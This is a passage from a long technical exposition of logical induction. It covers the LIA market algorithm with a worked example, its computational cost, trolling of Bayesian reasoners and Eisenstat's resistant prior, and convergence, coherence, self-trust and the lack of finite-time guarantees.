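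LIAₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁).

On the first day there are no earlier prices. Each day's list is finite, because only sentences that appear in the firm's strategy can have a price above zero.

Suppose that some efficient trader could exploit these prices, and that it is trader k on the list. It misses its first k − 1 days, but that changes its worth by only a finite amount, so it still exploits the market. Some copy of it, with budget b, does so too. The firm holds 2^(−k−b) of everything this copy holds, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. So in every plausible world

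firm's worth ≥ 2^(−k−b) × copy's worth − 2.

For example, if k is 3 and b is 4, the firm owns 1/128 of the copy, and once the copy is $12,800 ahead in some plausible world, the firm is at least $98 ahead there. The copy's possible gains have no limit, so the firm's have none either. But MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that the firm never gains more than a dollar in any world, which is a contradiction. So no efficient trader exploits LIA's prices. The same inequality limits what any one trader can win, and a later section uses that limit to count LIA's errors.

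The trader from the previous section that runs the market's own program before it bets is too slow to appear on the list.

### One day worked by hand

Suppose the first two traders on the list trade only in a sentence A that nobody has proved or refuted. At a price of P dollars, trader 1 orders 0.8 − P shares, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. Trader 2 orders 0.2 − P shares. Neither can lose more than 16 cents in a day, so on the first two days even a $1 budget makes no difference. The weights of trader 1's copies are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. The weights of trader 2's copies add up to 1/4. On day 2 the firm therefore orders

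½(0.8 − P) + ¼(0.2 − P) = 0.45 − 0.75P

shares, which is zero when P is 0.60. At 60 cents, trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.4. With their weights, each of these comes to a tenth of a share, so they cancel.

The price is a weighted average of 80 cents and 20 cents, with trader 1 counting twice as much as trader 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare LIA to ensemble methods in machine learning, which similarly combine the predictions of many models.

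MarketMaker may return a price other than 60 cents, because the tolerance on day 2 is 25 cents. The table shows what the firm could gain at four prices.

| Price of A | Firm's order | Gain if A is true | Gain if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | buys 0.45 | $0.45 | $0 |
| $0.50 | buys 0.075 | $0.0375 | −$0.0375 |
| $0.60 | none | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | sells 0.30 | $0 | $0.30 |

A search that tries 0, 100 and then 50 cents rejects the first two prices and returns the third. Any price between about 19 and 95 cents would have passed. If the firm placed the same order on day 10, only prices between about 59.7 and 60.2 cents would pass.

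The example also shows how LIA learns from a proof. Suppose the deductive process now publishes A. For simplicity, suppose also that no other traders join and that each day's price makes the orders cancel exactly. At 60 cents, trader 2 loses 40 cents on each of the 0.4 shares it sells, or 16 cents a day. Its $1 copy stops within about a week, which halves trader 2's weight and raises the price to 68 cents. About six days later the $2 copy stops, and the price rises to 73 cents. Trader 1 loses nothing in any world that is still plausible, so it keeps its full weight and the price climbs towards 80 cents.

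The price can rise above 80 cents only if a trader buys above that level, such as one that orders 1 − P shares. Trader 1 would then be selling at a loss, and its copies would run out of money too. Apart from proofs that the traders work out for themselves, theorems affect LIA's prices only by determining which traders can still afford to bet.

### What a day costs

All three subroutines take a lot of computation. TradingFirm runs the first n programs on its list, each with its own time limit. Each limit is a polynomial, but the degrees can keep rising along the list. If the limit for trader k were nᵏ steps, the twentieth trader could take 20²⁰ steps on the day it joins. That is about 10²⁶ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second more than three billion years.

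Budgeter has to find the worst plausible world for each trader. The paper's method goes through every combination of truth values for the sentences involved and discards those that conflict with the published theorems. A set of 100 unrelated sentences has about 10³⁰ combinations, and nobody knows a general way to avoid exponential time.

MarketMaker searches for the prices of all the sentences at once. If it tried only 100 prices for each of 30 sentences, there would be 10⁶⁰ lists of prices to check. In the paper, MarketMaker checks each list against every combination of truth values, but there is a faster way to do this check. Since MarketMaker's worlds needn't obey logic, one can pick the truth value that is best for the trader separately for each sentence and add up the gains. Budgeter can't use this shortcut because its worlds must be consistent with the theorems.

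Steep strategies can make the computation take longer than exponential time. Squaring the number 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, so a trader can use a short formula to order 2¹⁰²⁴ × (1/2 − P²) shares. Even if this were the only trader, MarketMaker could accept only fractional prices whose denominators have more than 150 digits. The firm would also have to process a separate copy of the trader for each budget up to C, and C would have more than 300 digits. Each further squaring roughly doubles the number of digits.

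The work on any given day is still limited, because the formulas show how quickly the firm's order changes with the prices, and therefore how fine a grid of prices the search needs. But Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for LIA. They call it "underspecified", because it depends heavily on the order in which one lists the traders and the rational numbers. In the example above, a different listing order could have produced any rational price from 19 to 95 cents on day 2. They expect that any logical inductor has to trade running speed against how quickly its prices settle, and leave measuring that trade-off as an open problem.

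At least one implementation of the paper's algorithm exists, a small package called *Logical induction in Python* that favors simplicity over efficiency, according to its description. The user supplies the trading strategies, so the package protects its prices only against those strategies, not against every efficient trader. In the example on its page, after one observation it gives "the sky is blue" a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a probability of 0. These prices are incoherent, since the first sentence implies the second. The algorithm allows such prices on an early day as long as the traders in play gain little from them. The page gives no running times.

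### Changing the traders' time limit

The proof needs only a list of traders that a program can go through, with a time limit for each, so the limits needn't be polynomial and can be changed without altering the rest of LIA. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* builds its market Slow this way, using longer limits. These still admit every polynomial-time trader, so Slow also meets the original criterion. Shorter limits would make TradingFirm's programs faster to run, but Budgeter and MarketMaker would still have to process an exponential number of cases whenever the strategies involve many sentences.

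The same algorithm can also be used to protect against slower traders. As the previous section explained, a market withstands exponential-time traders if its prices on day n are those of a logical inductor on day N = 2^(2ⁿ). The days have to be this far apart. Suppose a trader needs 2^(n³) steps on day n. From n = 10 onwards, 2ⁿ is larger than n³, so the trader needs fewer than N steps, which is within polynomial time in N. If N were only 2ⁿ, the same trader would need N^(n²) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in N.

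The new market's extra strength comes entirely from renumbering the days. Its tenth day is day 2¹⁰²⁴ of the original, a number with 309 digits, and computing that day's prices still takes all the work it took in the original. A market can therefore learn a pattern in fewer days than another and still take longer to do it, so judging a logical inductor's speed requires knowing how much computing each day takes as well as the number of days.

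### Can every logical inductor be read as a market?

LIA sets its prices by simulating traders, but the criterion doesn't require this, and another logical inductor could set its prices differently. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), John Wentworth argues that any logical inductor's prices can still be described as the prices of a market in which all the efficient traders take part. He compares this to showing that every decision procedure with certain good properties can be represented as maximising expected utility, rather than only that maximising expected utility has those properties.

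His argument starts with a single trader T and any sequence of prices. A second trader M, which stands for the rest of the market, always places the opposite order to T. If T buys 0.2 shares of A at 60 cents, M sells 0.2 shares at the same price. The orders cancel, so the market clears at the given prices.

So far this works for any prices, including bad ones. Wentworth rules out bad prices by giving both traders budgets. M loses whatever T gains. If T exploits the prices, M's losses have no limit, so M goes broke whatever its budget. For example, if A is a published theorem and its price stays at 60 cents, M loses 8 cents a day on those 0.2 shares and eventually has to stop. But if T can't exploit the prices, its gains are limited in any plausible world, and so are M's losses. With a budget above that limit, M can take the other side of T's trades forever.

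The same argument works for infinitely many traders as long as their budgets add up to a finite amount. T becomes the weighted sum of all the efficient traders, much as in TradingFirm, and M takes the opposite side of that sum. On Wentworth's account, logical inductors can differ only in how they divide the budgets among the efficient traders and in what the extra trader M does.

A commenter objected that LIA isn't a market in this sense, because the firm trades against MarketMaker's prices and no trader takes the other side, but agreed that one can always add such a trader. The argument as Wentworth states it also has a gap. If M orders exactly the opposite of T at every price, the market clears at every price, so the traders' orders don't explain the prices. The gap closes if M also orders, for each sentence, a number of shares equal to the target price minus the current price. This extra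 order is zero at the target prices, so the market still clears there, and as long as M stays within its budget, it clears at no other prices.

With this repair, M needs to have the target prices built into it, so the argument describes prices that someone already has and doesn't help compute them. Wentworth points out that simulating all the traders may not be the only way to build a logical inductor, so his result leaves open whether another method could need much less computation than LIA.

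## How beliefs settle over time

LIA revises its prices by letting traders win and lose money. A more familiar method, Bayesian updating, starts with a probability distribution over sentences and conditions it on each theorem as it appears. But someone who chooses which theorems a reasoner that does this sees can push the probability it assigns to an open question up and down forever, without telling it anything false.

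### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

Abram Demski calls such a person a troll. The reasoner in his *All Mathematicians are Trollable* starts with probabilities that a program can calculate and that obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". It gives every theorem of arithmetic some positive probability, since otherwise it couldn't condition on that theorem later. The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, begins by supposing that the reasoner is unsure about a sentence x.

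The troll looks for a theorem t to which the reasoner assigns a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by comparing these probabilities with 1/2. But it is a standard result in the theory of computation that no program that always gives an answer can answer "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence.

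The troll keeps t to itself and publishes "if x then t", which is also a theorem because t is. Conditioning on it removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which had at least half of x's probability. It removes no cases where x is false. The odds on x, meaning P(x) / P(not x), therefore become

P(x and t) / P(not x) ≤ ½ × P(x) / P(not x).

The troll can repeat this with new theorems as long as the reasoner is unsure about x. If each theorem halves the odds, a reasoner who started at 50% goes to 33%, then 20%, then 11%, and reaches about 0.1% after ten theorems. To raise the probability instead, the troll finds theorems that the reasoner thinks are unlikely if x is false, and publishes "if not x then t". Twenty of these take the reasoner from 0.1% to 99.9%.

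Mathematicians react to real theorems in a similar way. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who finds this hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom after learning that it implies the paradox.

The reasoner applies Bayes' theorem correctly at every step, and the troll succeeds because of the theorems it leaves out. Suppose the reasoner thought t 50% likely whether or not x was true. Publishing "if x then t" halves the odds on x, but publishing t as well would restore them exactly. Demski shows that the swings can continue even if every theorem eventually appears, using a variant in which the reasoner conditions on the fact that t has a proof. A troll can insert extra theorems into any sequence of theorems so that the probabilities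 of some sentences keep coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

The reasoner's belief in a sentence can swing forever only if nobody ever proves or refutes it. But even when someone eventually settles a sentence, a troll can first make the reasoner as confident of the wrong answer as the troll likes. Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about mathematicians "trolling themselves", since they choose which proofs to look for and might find them in a misleading order.

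One suggested remedy was for the reasoner to consider who is choosing the theorems. If someone shows you only blue balls from a pit, what you should conclude about the rest depends on whether she picked the blue ones at random. Demski had not found a good way to model this. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016) he sketched a result suggesting that trolling is fairly easy, partly because no single theorem has to halve the odds. Seven theorems that each reduced the odds by a tenth would together cut them by more than half.

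### A prior that resists the troll

Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that limits how far a troll can push the probability of each sentence. Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The reasoner imagines sentences being drawn at random, one after another, forever. Each draw produces sentence s with a fixed positive chance μ(s), and these chances add up to 1. A drawn sentence is kept unless the logic of "and", "or" and "not" shows that it contradicts those already kept. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the chance that it is ever kept.

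Demski had proposed a similar lottery before. In that version, as Jeremy Hahn describes it, shorter sentences were more likely to be drawn, and the lottery skipped any sentence that contradicted the earlier draws or followed from them. No program can check for every logical contradiction, so one could keep improving an approximation of these probabilities without knowing how close it was. Eisenstat's version checks only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a program can do. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) explains that one can calculate its probabilities to within any chosen error, because there is a known point by which the lottery has almost certainly drawn either the sentence or its negation.

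Eisenstat's new idea was to change what the reasoner conditions on. When s is the nth sentence to appear, the reasoner conditions on "the nth draw was s", so the lottery simply continues from draw n + 1. If a sentence x doesn't contradict anything so far, the next draw is x with a chance of at least μ(x). The chance may be higher, because nature discards some of the other sentences. The same reasoning applies to "not x", so while x is still open,

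μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

The troll can still publish "if x then t", which rules out every later sequence that contains both x and "not t". But the next draw could still be x, so no number of such theorems can bring the probability of x below μ(x).

The probabilities also converge. For an open sentence x, one can choose a finite set of sentences so large that nature will almost certainly draw x or "not x" before it draws anything outside the set. There are only finitely many logical relations among the sentences in the set, so after some day the reasoner learns no new ones. From then on, a new theorem can change the probability of x only if nature draws a sentence outside the set before x or "not x", which is very unlikely. The limit depends on which theorems appear but not on their order.

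The bounds are wide for most sentences. The chances add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, pointed out that all but finitely many sentences can therefore swing between 1% and 99%. Another commenter called the method "a bit cheaty" because the reasoner never learns the troll's habits. After a long run of theorems chosen to count against x, it still expects the next one to come from the same lottery. Demski still considered logical induction the gold standard.

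### Why a logical inductor's prices converge

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for each sentence tends to a limit. Otherwise a trader could make unlimited money by buying low and selling high.

Suppose the price of a sentence A is at most 40 cents on infinitely many days and at least 60 cents on infinitely many others. A trader might buy one share on every cheap day and sell one on every expensive day. But if the runs of cheap days keep getting longer, its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market.

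The trader therefore has to cap its holdings. Suppose it never holds more than one share. Each day it buys a fraction b of whatever it still lacks and sells a fraction s of whatever it holds. The fraction b is 1 when the price is 40 cents or less, and falls steadily to 0 at 45 cents. The fraction s is 0 up to 55 cents and rises steadily to 1 at 60 cents. If the trader held H shares after yesterday's trade, today's order is

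b(1 − H) − sH.

This order varies continuously with prices, as the definition of a trader requires. The formula for H gets only one step longer each day, so the trader can write it out in polynomial time.

The trader always pays at most 45 cents a share and always sells for at least 55. If it has sold S shares in total and now holds H, it must have bought S + H. Its cash is therefore at least

0.55S − 0.45(S + H) = 0.10S − 0.45H

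dollars. Since H is at most 1 and shares are never worth less than nothing, the trader's worth in every plausible world is at least 0.10S − 0.45 dollars. It is never more than 45 cents down. On a day at 40 cents or less it fills its holding to one share, and by the next day at 60 cents or more it has sold at least one. So S grows without limit if the swings never end, and the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor doesn't allow that, so the swings must end. The same argument works for any two price levels, and a later section uses it to count the swings.

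The proof makes no assumption about how the theorems are chosen. LIA's prices converge even if the deductive process is a program that reads yesterday's prices and publishes whatever will disturb them most. By contrast, if a troll makes a Bayesian reasoner's probability for some sentence swing forever, the trader above can exploit that reasoner. The reasoner therefore fails the logical induction criterion, even though it obeys the laws of "and", "or" and "not" every day and always applies Bayes' theorem correctly.

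A troll can still move a logical inductor's prices for a while, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result that limits this for certain sequences of sentences. Suppose one fast program outputs a sentence for each day n, another outputs a probability for each sentence, and the sentences' limiting prices approach these probabilities as n grows. Then for large n, the price of the nth sentence is close to its probability from day n onward, so a troll who starts on day n can cause only small swings in that price.

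### Coherence in the limit, and room for doubt

The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The limiting price is $1 for every theorem and $0 for every refutable sentence. If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the limiting prices of A and B. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 1964 result by Haim Gaifman that these three conditions are enough to define a probability distribution over the consistent ways of answering every question the axioms leave open.

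Each condition holds because a trader would profit if it failed. For example, suppose the limiting prices of A and B are 30 and 40 cents, but the limiting price of "A or B" is 80 cents. Once the deductive process has published "not both A and B" and the prices are close to their limits, a trader can sell a share of "A or B" and buy a share each of A and B. It takes in about 80 cents and pays about 70. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps about 10 cents, and it can repeat the trade every day.

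Coherence in the limit isn't hard to achieve, and an algorithm Demski published in 2012 already had it. A logical inductor is also non-dogmatic, meaning that a sentence's price tends to $1 only if the axioms prove it and to $0 only if they refute it. The trader behind this result, described in an earlier section, keeps buying as the price falls towards $0. How far the limit must stay from $0 and $1 depends on the sentence's complexity.

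A stronger version applies to infinitely many sentences at once. If a program can list them and they are consistent with the axioms, the limiting price of the conjunction of the first n stays above some fixed positive amount, however large n is. For example, a logical inductor might start with pure logic and none of the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic. If it gave each axiom a probability of 99% given the ones before, the first thousand together would have a probability of only about 0.004%, and the figure would keep falling towards zero as more axioms were included. The theorem rules this out, so the inductor always leaves some probability that all the axioms are true. It can then condition on the axioms if someone proposes them, and the conditional prices again form a logical inductor.

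### Why it can't be sure of every true general law

Suppose that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach conjectured, but that the axioms don't prove it. A reasoner could check 4, 6, 8 and so on forever without finding an exception. Gaifman suggested that its confidence in the conjecture should then approach certainty. A simple program can do this by pricing every universal claim at $1 until it finds a counterexample. It is harder to do this while keeping the rest of one's beliefs coherent.

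Will Sawin and Demski proved at a 2013 workshop that no computable method can become certain of every true universal claim and have some plausible coherence properties without doing badly on other sentences. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), such a method must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that…".

A sentence about the reasoner's own prices shows the conflict. Let Z be the sentence "for every k and every day N, there is a day after N when the price of Z is below 1/k dollars". Z is true if its price keeps coming arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose Z is false. Then for some k and N, perhaps 50 and 1,000, the price never falls below 2 cents after day 1,000. This is a true universal claim, and one can check it for any given day by running the reasoner's program, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. But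 the claim contradicts Z, so a reasoner with even modest coherence must let the price of Z fall to zero. This is impossible if the price never falls below 2 cents after day 1,000, so Z must be true. Since the price of Z converges, it must then converge to zero, and the reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false.

A non-dogmatic reasoner never settles on probability zero for a true sentence, because true axioms can't refute it. So a coherent reasoner can't be non-dogmatic, computable and certain in the limit of every true universal claim. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a distribution in 2013 that keeps the certainty about universal claims, but no program can approximate it. Logical inductors are computable, coherent in the limit and non-dogmatic, so they can't become certain of every true universal claim.

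The consistency of Peano arithmetic is one example. It is the universal claim that no proof from the axioms ends in a contradiction, which one can check proof by proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms don't prove this claim if they are consistent. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to give nearly $1, by day n, to the claim that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction, but its price for the general claim settles below $1. This limit seems reasonable, since checking instances is not a proof. It does mean that the reasoner never becomes certain of some simple truths, even with unlimited time and evidence.

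### Knowing its own prices

The language of arithmetic can describe any program, so a logical inductor over arithmetic also has prices for claims about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices become accurate over time. Suppose a fast program outputs a sentence and a price range for each day n. If that day's price is inside the range by at least a small margin, the inductor's price for the claim "today's price of this sentence is in this range" tends to $1 as n grows. If the price is outside the range by at least a small margin, the price of the claim tends to $0. For example, if the inductor prices Goldbach's conjecture at 72 cents on some late day, its price for the claim that this price is between 70 and 75 cents should be close to $1.

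The market prices claims about its own prices, and traders keep those prices accurate because they can see the day's prices before they bet. If a true claim about today's price is priced too low, a trader buys it and collects when the deductive process eventually proves what the market's program output that day.

The theorem gives no guarantee when the price is exactly at the edge of the range, because continuous traders can't bet precisely enough there. The prices of the self-referential sentences discussed earlier end up at this edge, which is how the inductor avoids the paradox.

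### Expecting no change on average

Claims about future prices require a definition of expected value. Let X be an unknown quantity between 0 and 1, such as a price on a later day. On day n, the inductor's expected value for X is the average of its prices for "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on, up to "X > (n − 1)/n". For example, if the four prices on day 4 are 100, 90, 50 and 20 cents, the expected value is 0.65.

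The theorem on no expected net update applies to sentences, one for each day n, that a fast program can write out. As n grows, the inductor's price on day n for that day's sentence gets ever closer to its expected value, also on day n, for the sentence's price on a later day f(n). The day f(n) can be extremely remote, as long as a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself.

Suppose A costs 60 cents today and the inductor expects the price to be either 90 or 30 cents later. It should give the two prices equal probability, since their average is then 60. If it gave 90 cents a probability of two thirds, the average would be 70, and a trader could buy A for 60 cents and sell the bundle of claims about the later price for 70. On the later day, the trader would sell A at its new price and use the money to cover what it owes on the bundle, which is the same amount apart from a small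 rounding error. The trader would keep about 10 cents whichever price A reached.

The inductor may still expect the price to move a lot, as it does here, as long as it expects the rises and falls to balance out on average. That expectation can be wrong on any given day. A troll can push the price in one direction for some time by revealing theorems the inductor didn't foresee, but if an efficient trader could keep predicting such moves, it could make unlimited profit from them.

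### Trusting later beliefs

Self-trust requires more than expecting no change on average, because a reasoner could expect that and still think its later opinions worthless. Roughly, a logical inductor gives A a probability of at least p today, conditional on its price for A on a later day being above p. For example, if it gives a 40% probability to the price being above 80 cents in a thousand days, then today's price for "A is true, and my price in a thousand days will be above 80 cents" should be at least about 0.8 × 40 = 32 cents. As with the previous theorem, this holds for sequences of sentences, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

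The exact statement has to replace this sharp cut-off with a gradual one. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price in a thousand days is below 80 cents. If that price turns out to be above 80 cents, the sentence is false, so its probability given such a price should be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give a later price of 80 cents no weight, and increase the weight steadily until it reaches its full value at a price slightly above 80 cents.

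Around 1900, David Hilbert and other mathematicians searched for logics that could justify their own methods. Gödel, Kleene and Rosser later showed that strong forms of such self-trust are impossible in formal proof. A logical inductor avoids this limit by using probabilities and requiring only approximate self-trust.

Self-trust also bears on a dilemma that Demski raised in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. An agent that doesn't revise its opinions by conditioning on proofs would want to rewrite itself to do so, but an agent that does is easier to troll. A logical inductor's prices don't come from conditioning a fixed prior, yet it still comes to trust its later prices. This makes the dilemma look less severe but doesn't remove it, because the self-trust theorem covers beliefs in the long run, while Demski was asking what an agent would choose to do.

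### Can it trust its final beliefs?

The self-trust theorem applies to any later day that a program can compute, but not to the limiting price, which the inductor doesn't reach on any day and no program can compute in general. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked whether some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic could trust its limit too. He wanted a proof from the axioms that every limiting price exists, and he wanted the current price of each sentence to approach the expected value of its limiting price.

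Meeting the first condition alone is easy. We can modify LIA to set all prices to zero forever if the published theorems ever contradict each other. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens and the prices are unchanged. But we can now prove from the axioms that the prices converge, because they converge whether or not arithmetic is consistent.

The change makes the second condition fail, even for a sentence as trivial as "1 = 1". The sentence's price tends to $1, but the axioms prove only that its limiting price is $1 if arithmetic is consistent and $0 if it isn't. The expected limiting price, in dollars, is therefore the inductor's probability that arithmetic is consistent, which settles below 1, as shown above. If that probability settles at 0.9, the inductor eventually prices "1 = 1" at nearly $1, but its expected limiting price is about $0.90.

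A commenter proposed that if the program finds a contradiction, it should switch to publishing some other set of sentences that don't contradict each other. One could then prove from the axioms that the prices converge to something sensible in either case. The commenter later found a false step in the argument and concluded that the construction was probably broken. They also sketched a proof that the problem doesn't arise for days that a program can name. Conditional on arithmetic being consistent, LIA's expected price on such a day still approaches today's price, so the probability it assigns to inconsistency makes no difference there.

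Garrabrant suggested starting with an inductor that accepts a new sentence only if it doesn't contradict the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". One could then prove from the axioms that the program is a logical inductor over some consistent set of sentences, though not that the set is Peano arithmetic.

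## Why the criterion guarantees nothing by a given day

The theorems about a logical inductor's beliefs are asymptotic and give no day by which a property must hold. Studying the proofs more carefully couldn't produce such a day from the criterion alone, because a market can be arbitrarily bad for any finite time and still satisfy the criterion.

### A billion days of nonsense

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, such as zero for every sentence, the result is still a logical inductor. More generally, if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is.

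This is because exploitation depends only on whether a trader's gains and losses are bounded. If a trader exploits the altered market, we want a second trader that places the same orders in the original market. It can't copy the first trader's formulas, because they may keep using early prices, which can differ between the two markets. For example, the first trader might buy a number of shares of A each day equal to A's price in dollars on day 1. If that price was $0.30 in the altered market and $0.80 in the original, a copy would buy 0.8 shares a day instead of 0.3. The second trader therefore replaces every reference to a price from the first billion days with that price's value in the altered market, stored as a constant.

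The two traders now hold the same shares at all times, and after day one billion they also pay the same prices. Their worth differs only by what they paid before then. If they trade at most one share a day, this difference is at most a billion dollars, and it never changes afterwards. A fixed difference doesn't affect whether a trader's losses are limited or its gains unlimited, so the second trader exploits the original market. But the original market is a logical inductor, so this is impossible. The same argument works with the two markets swapped.

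The proof requires that the second trader can look up the stored prices quickly. The trader can do this if each day's list has only finitely many prices above zero, as LIA's lists do, or if the nonsense follows a simple rule. Garrabrant and colleagues state the theorem for all markets, but it can fail without this condition. Suppose we replace LIA's day 1 prices with a computable list that gives the right answer, $1 or $0, to each of infinitely many questions about remote digits of pi. If no efficient method can predict those digits, LIA's later prices for these sentences stay near the average for such digits until the answers are proved. A fast trader can look up each answer in the day 1 prices, bet on it at the current price, and wait for the bet to settle before making another. This trader exploits the new market, although only one day's prices have changed.

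The criterion alone therefore can't yield a useful theorem of the form "every logical inductor does X by day t". For any finite price list that fails to do X, some logical inductor has that list on day t. This limit doesn't apply to LIA, whose prices follow a particular rule, and the next section gives bounds on LIA's errors.

Garrabrant and colleagues also use the theorem to prove that a logical inductor's conditional prices form another logical inductor. In the proof, they divide by the price of the condition, which must not come too close to zero. They can show that this price stays above some positive amount on all but finitely many days. The theorem lets them change the prices on the remaining days without affecting whether the market is a logical inductor.

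### What "in a timely manner" means

Many theorems in the 2016 paper show that a logical inductor will learn a pattern "in a timely manner". One of them, provability induction, applies to any fast program that writes out one theorem for each day. The inductor's price on day n for the nth theorem tends to $1, however long the proofs are.

For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. It can be proved for any particular input n by running the program, but the run might last until day 10ⁿ. For large enough n, a logical inductor is nearly certain of the claim about input n by day n, long before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

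The exact definition is that for every margin ε there is a day N such that

|price of the nth sentence on day n − its target| < ε for all n > N.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't limit how large N can be, and that convergence may take a very long time. So "timely" describes how far ahead of the proofs the inductor gets once it has learned a pattern, not how soon it learns the pattern.

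The inductor can do better than one theorem a day. If a fast program can list the theorems, it can also list only the first, fourth, ninth and so on, and provability induction applies to that list too. So the inductor eventually assigns a probability near 1 to theorem number n² by day n. For day 100, that would be the ten-thousandth theorem. But this faster pace again starts only after some unknown day, which may be later than the day for the original list.

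The informal proof of provability induction shows how slowly the correction might come. A trader buys a share in the day's theorem if it costs less than 1 − ε dollars, waits for the proof, and then looks for another cheap share. If the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 10ⁿ, a share bought on day 2 pays on day 100, and a share bought on day 100 pays on day 10¹⁰⁰, when the trader has collected on only two bets. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose this trader to make the proof easy and that a cleverer one would profit faster, but they don't work out how much faster.

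There is also no single day after which a logical inductor like LIA has learned every pattern. On day 1,000 its list of prices is finite, so it gives some theorem a price of zero. A fast program can write out that theorem for day 1,000 and "1 = 1" for every other day. Provability induction applies to this sequence, but the price on day 1,000 is as wrong as it could be. The same construction works for any other day. These sequences are contrived, but they show that on every day there are some the inductor hasn't yet learned, so "it learns every such sequence" doesn't describe its state on any particular day.

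### No program can work out the date

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate a separate date for each sentence either. This holds for a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, or over any other consistent theory that can describe all computations. The program would have to compute a function f that takes a sentence A and a margin ε and gives a day number. If A is a theorem, its price must stay above 1 − ε dollars after that day. If A isn't a theorem, f may give any number.

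Suppose some program did. We could then find out whether any sentence A is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- Look for a proof of A. If one turns up, answer "yes".
- For each whole number b, look for a day after f(A, 1/b) on which A costs at most 1 − 1/b dollars. If one turns up, answer "no".

If A is a theorem, the search for a proof eventually succeeds, but the search through prices never finds a qualifying day, because f guarantees that none exists.

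If A isn't a theorem, it has no proof. But a logical inductor is non-dogmatic, so the price of A settles below $1, perhaps at 93 cents. With b = 20, the second search looks for a day after f(A, 1/20) on which A costs 95 cents or less. It finds one because all sufficiently late days qualify. The two searches together would therefore always give the right answer, but no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem.

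This also shows that no computable function bounds the waiting time, because a function that always gave a late enough day would itself be a valid f. So for any computable function, however fast it grows, some theorem's price is still outside some margin after the day the function gives.

No program can calculate even a rough answer, such as a day after which A, if it is a theorem, always costs more than 75 cents. Suppose one could. We could then calculate this day for both A and "not A". Their limiting prices add up to $1, so on some later day one of the two costs 75 cents or less, and that one can't be a theorem. A program could therefore tell every theorem from every refutable sentence, which is also impossible, a fact the previous section used in its argument about trolls.

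The result also applies to timely learning. The sequence A, A, A, … is one of the simplest that a fast program can write out. A program that calculated N for every sequence would calculate it for this one, and so would compute f.

But the proof works only because f must handle every sentence, including those that nobody knows to be theorems. It doesn't exclude a bound for a narrower class, such as sums, where a program can tell which sentences are theorems. We can modify LIA to get such a bound. Each day we set the price of every published theorem to exactly $1 and let MarketMaker search for the other prices. A share of a published theorem bought at $1 can't gain or lose money in any plausible world, so the proof that LIA meets the criterion still works. A theorem's price now stays at $1 from the day the deductive process publishes it. For a sum of two 50-digit numbers, we can work out how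 long the proof could be, and so the latest day on which it could appear.

That bound isn't impressive, since the modified LIA works only by waiting for the proof. A more useful bound would give a day by which the inductor has learned some class of patterns *before* the proofs arrive. The uncomputability result doesn't rule out such a bound for a suitable class, but it would have to come from the details of a particular algorithm, because the criterion allows arbitrary prices for any finite number of days at the start.

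### When the answers arrive too late

A reasoner can learn from an error only after finding out about it, and in logical induction the time between pricing a sentence and seeing a proof may grow without limit. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study this difficulty in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Their forecaster has to predict the results of computations that are too large to run, using the results of smaller ones. They treat this as online learning, in which a forecaster makes one prediction after another and learns from the outcomes, but they put no limit on how late an outcome may arrive. Most of their analysis assumes that the outcomes are partly random.

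"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" shows that consistency, which roughly means eventually doing as well as the best available method, is impossible in general when feedback can be delayed without limit. It also shows that even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero.

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an example that helps explain why the criterion guarantees nothing by a given day. Sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain digit of pi is even and all false if it is odd. The digits are so far along in pi that nobody can compute them in time, so a good forecaster gives every sentence 50%.

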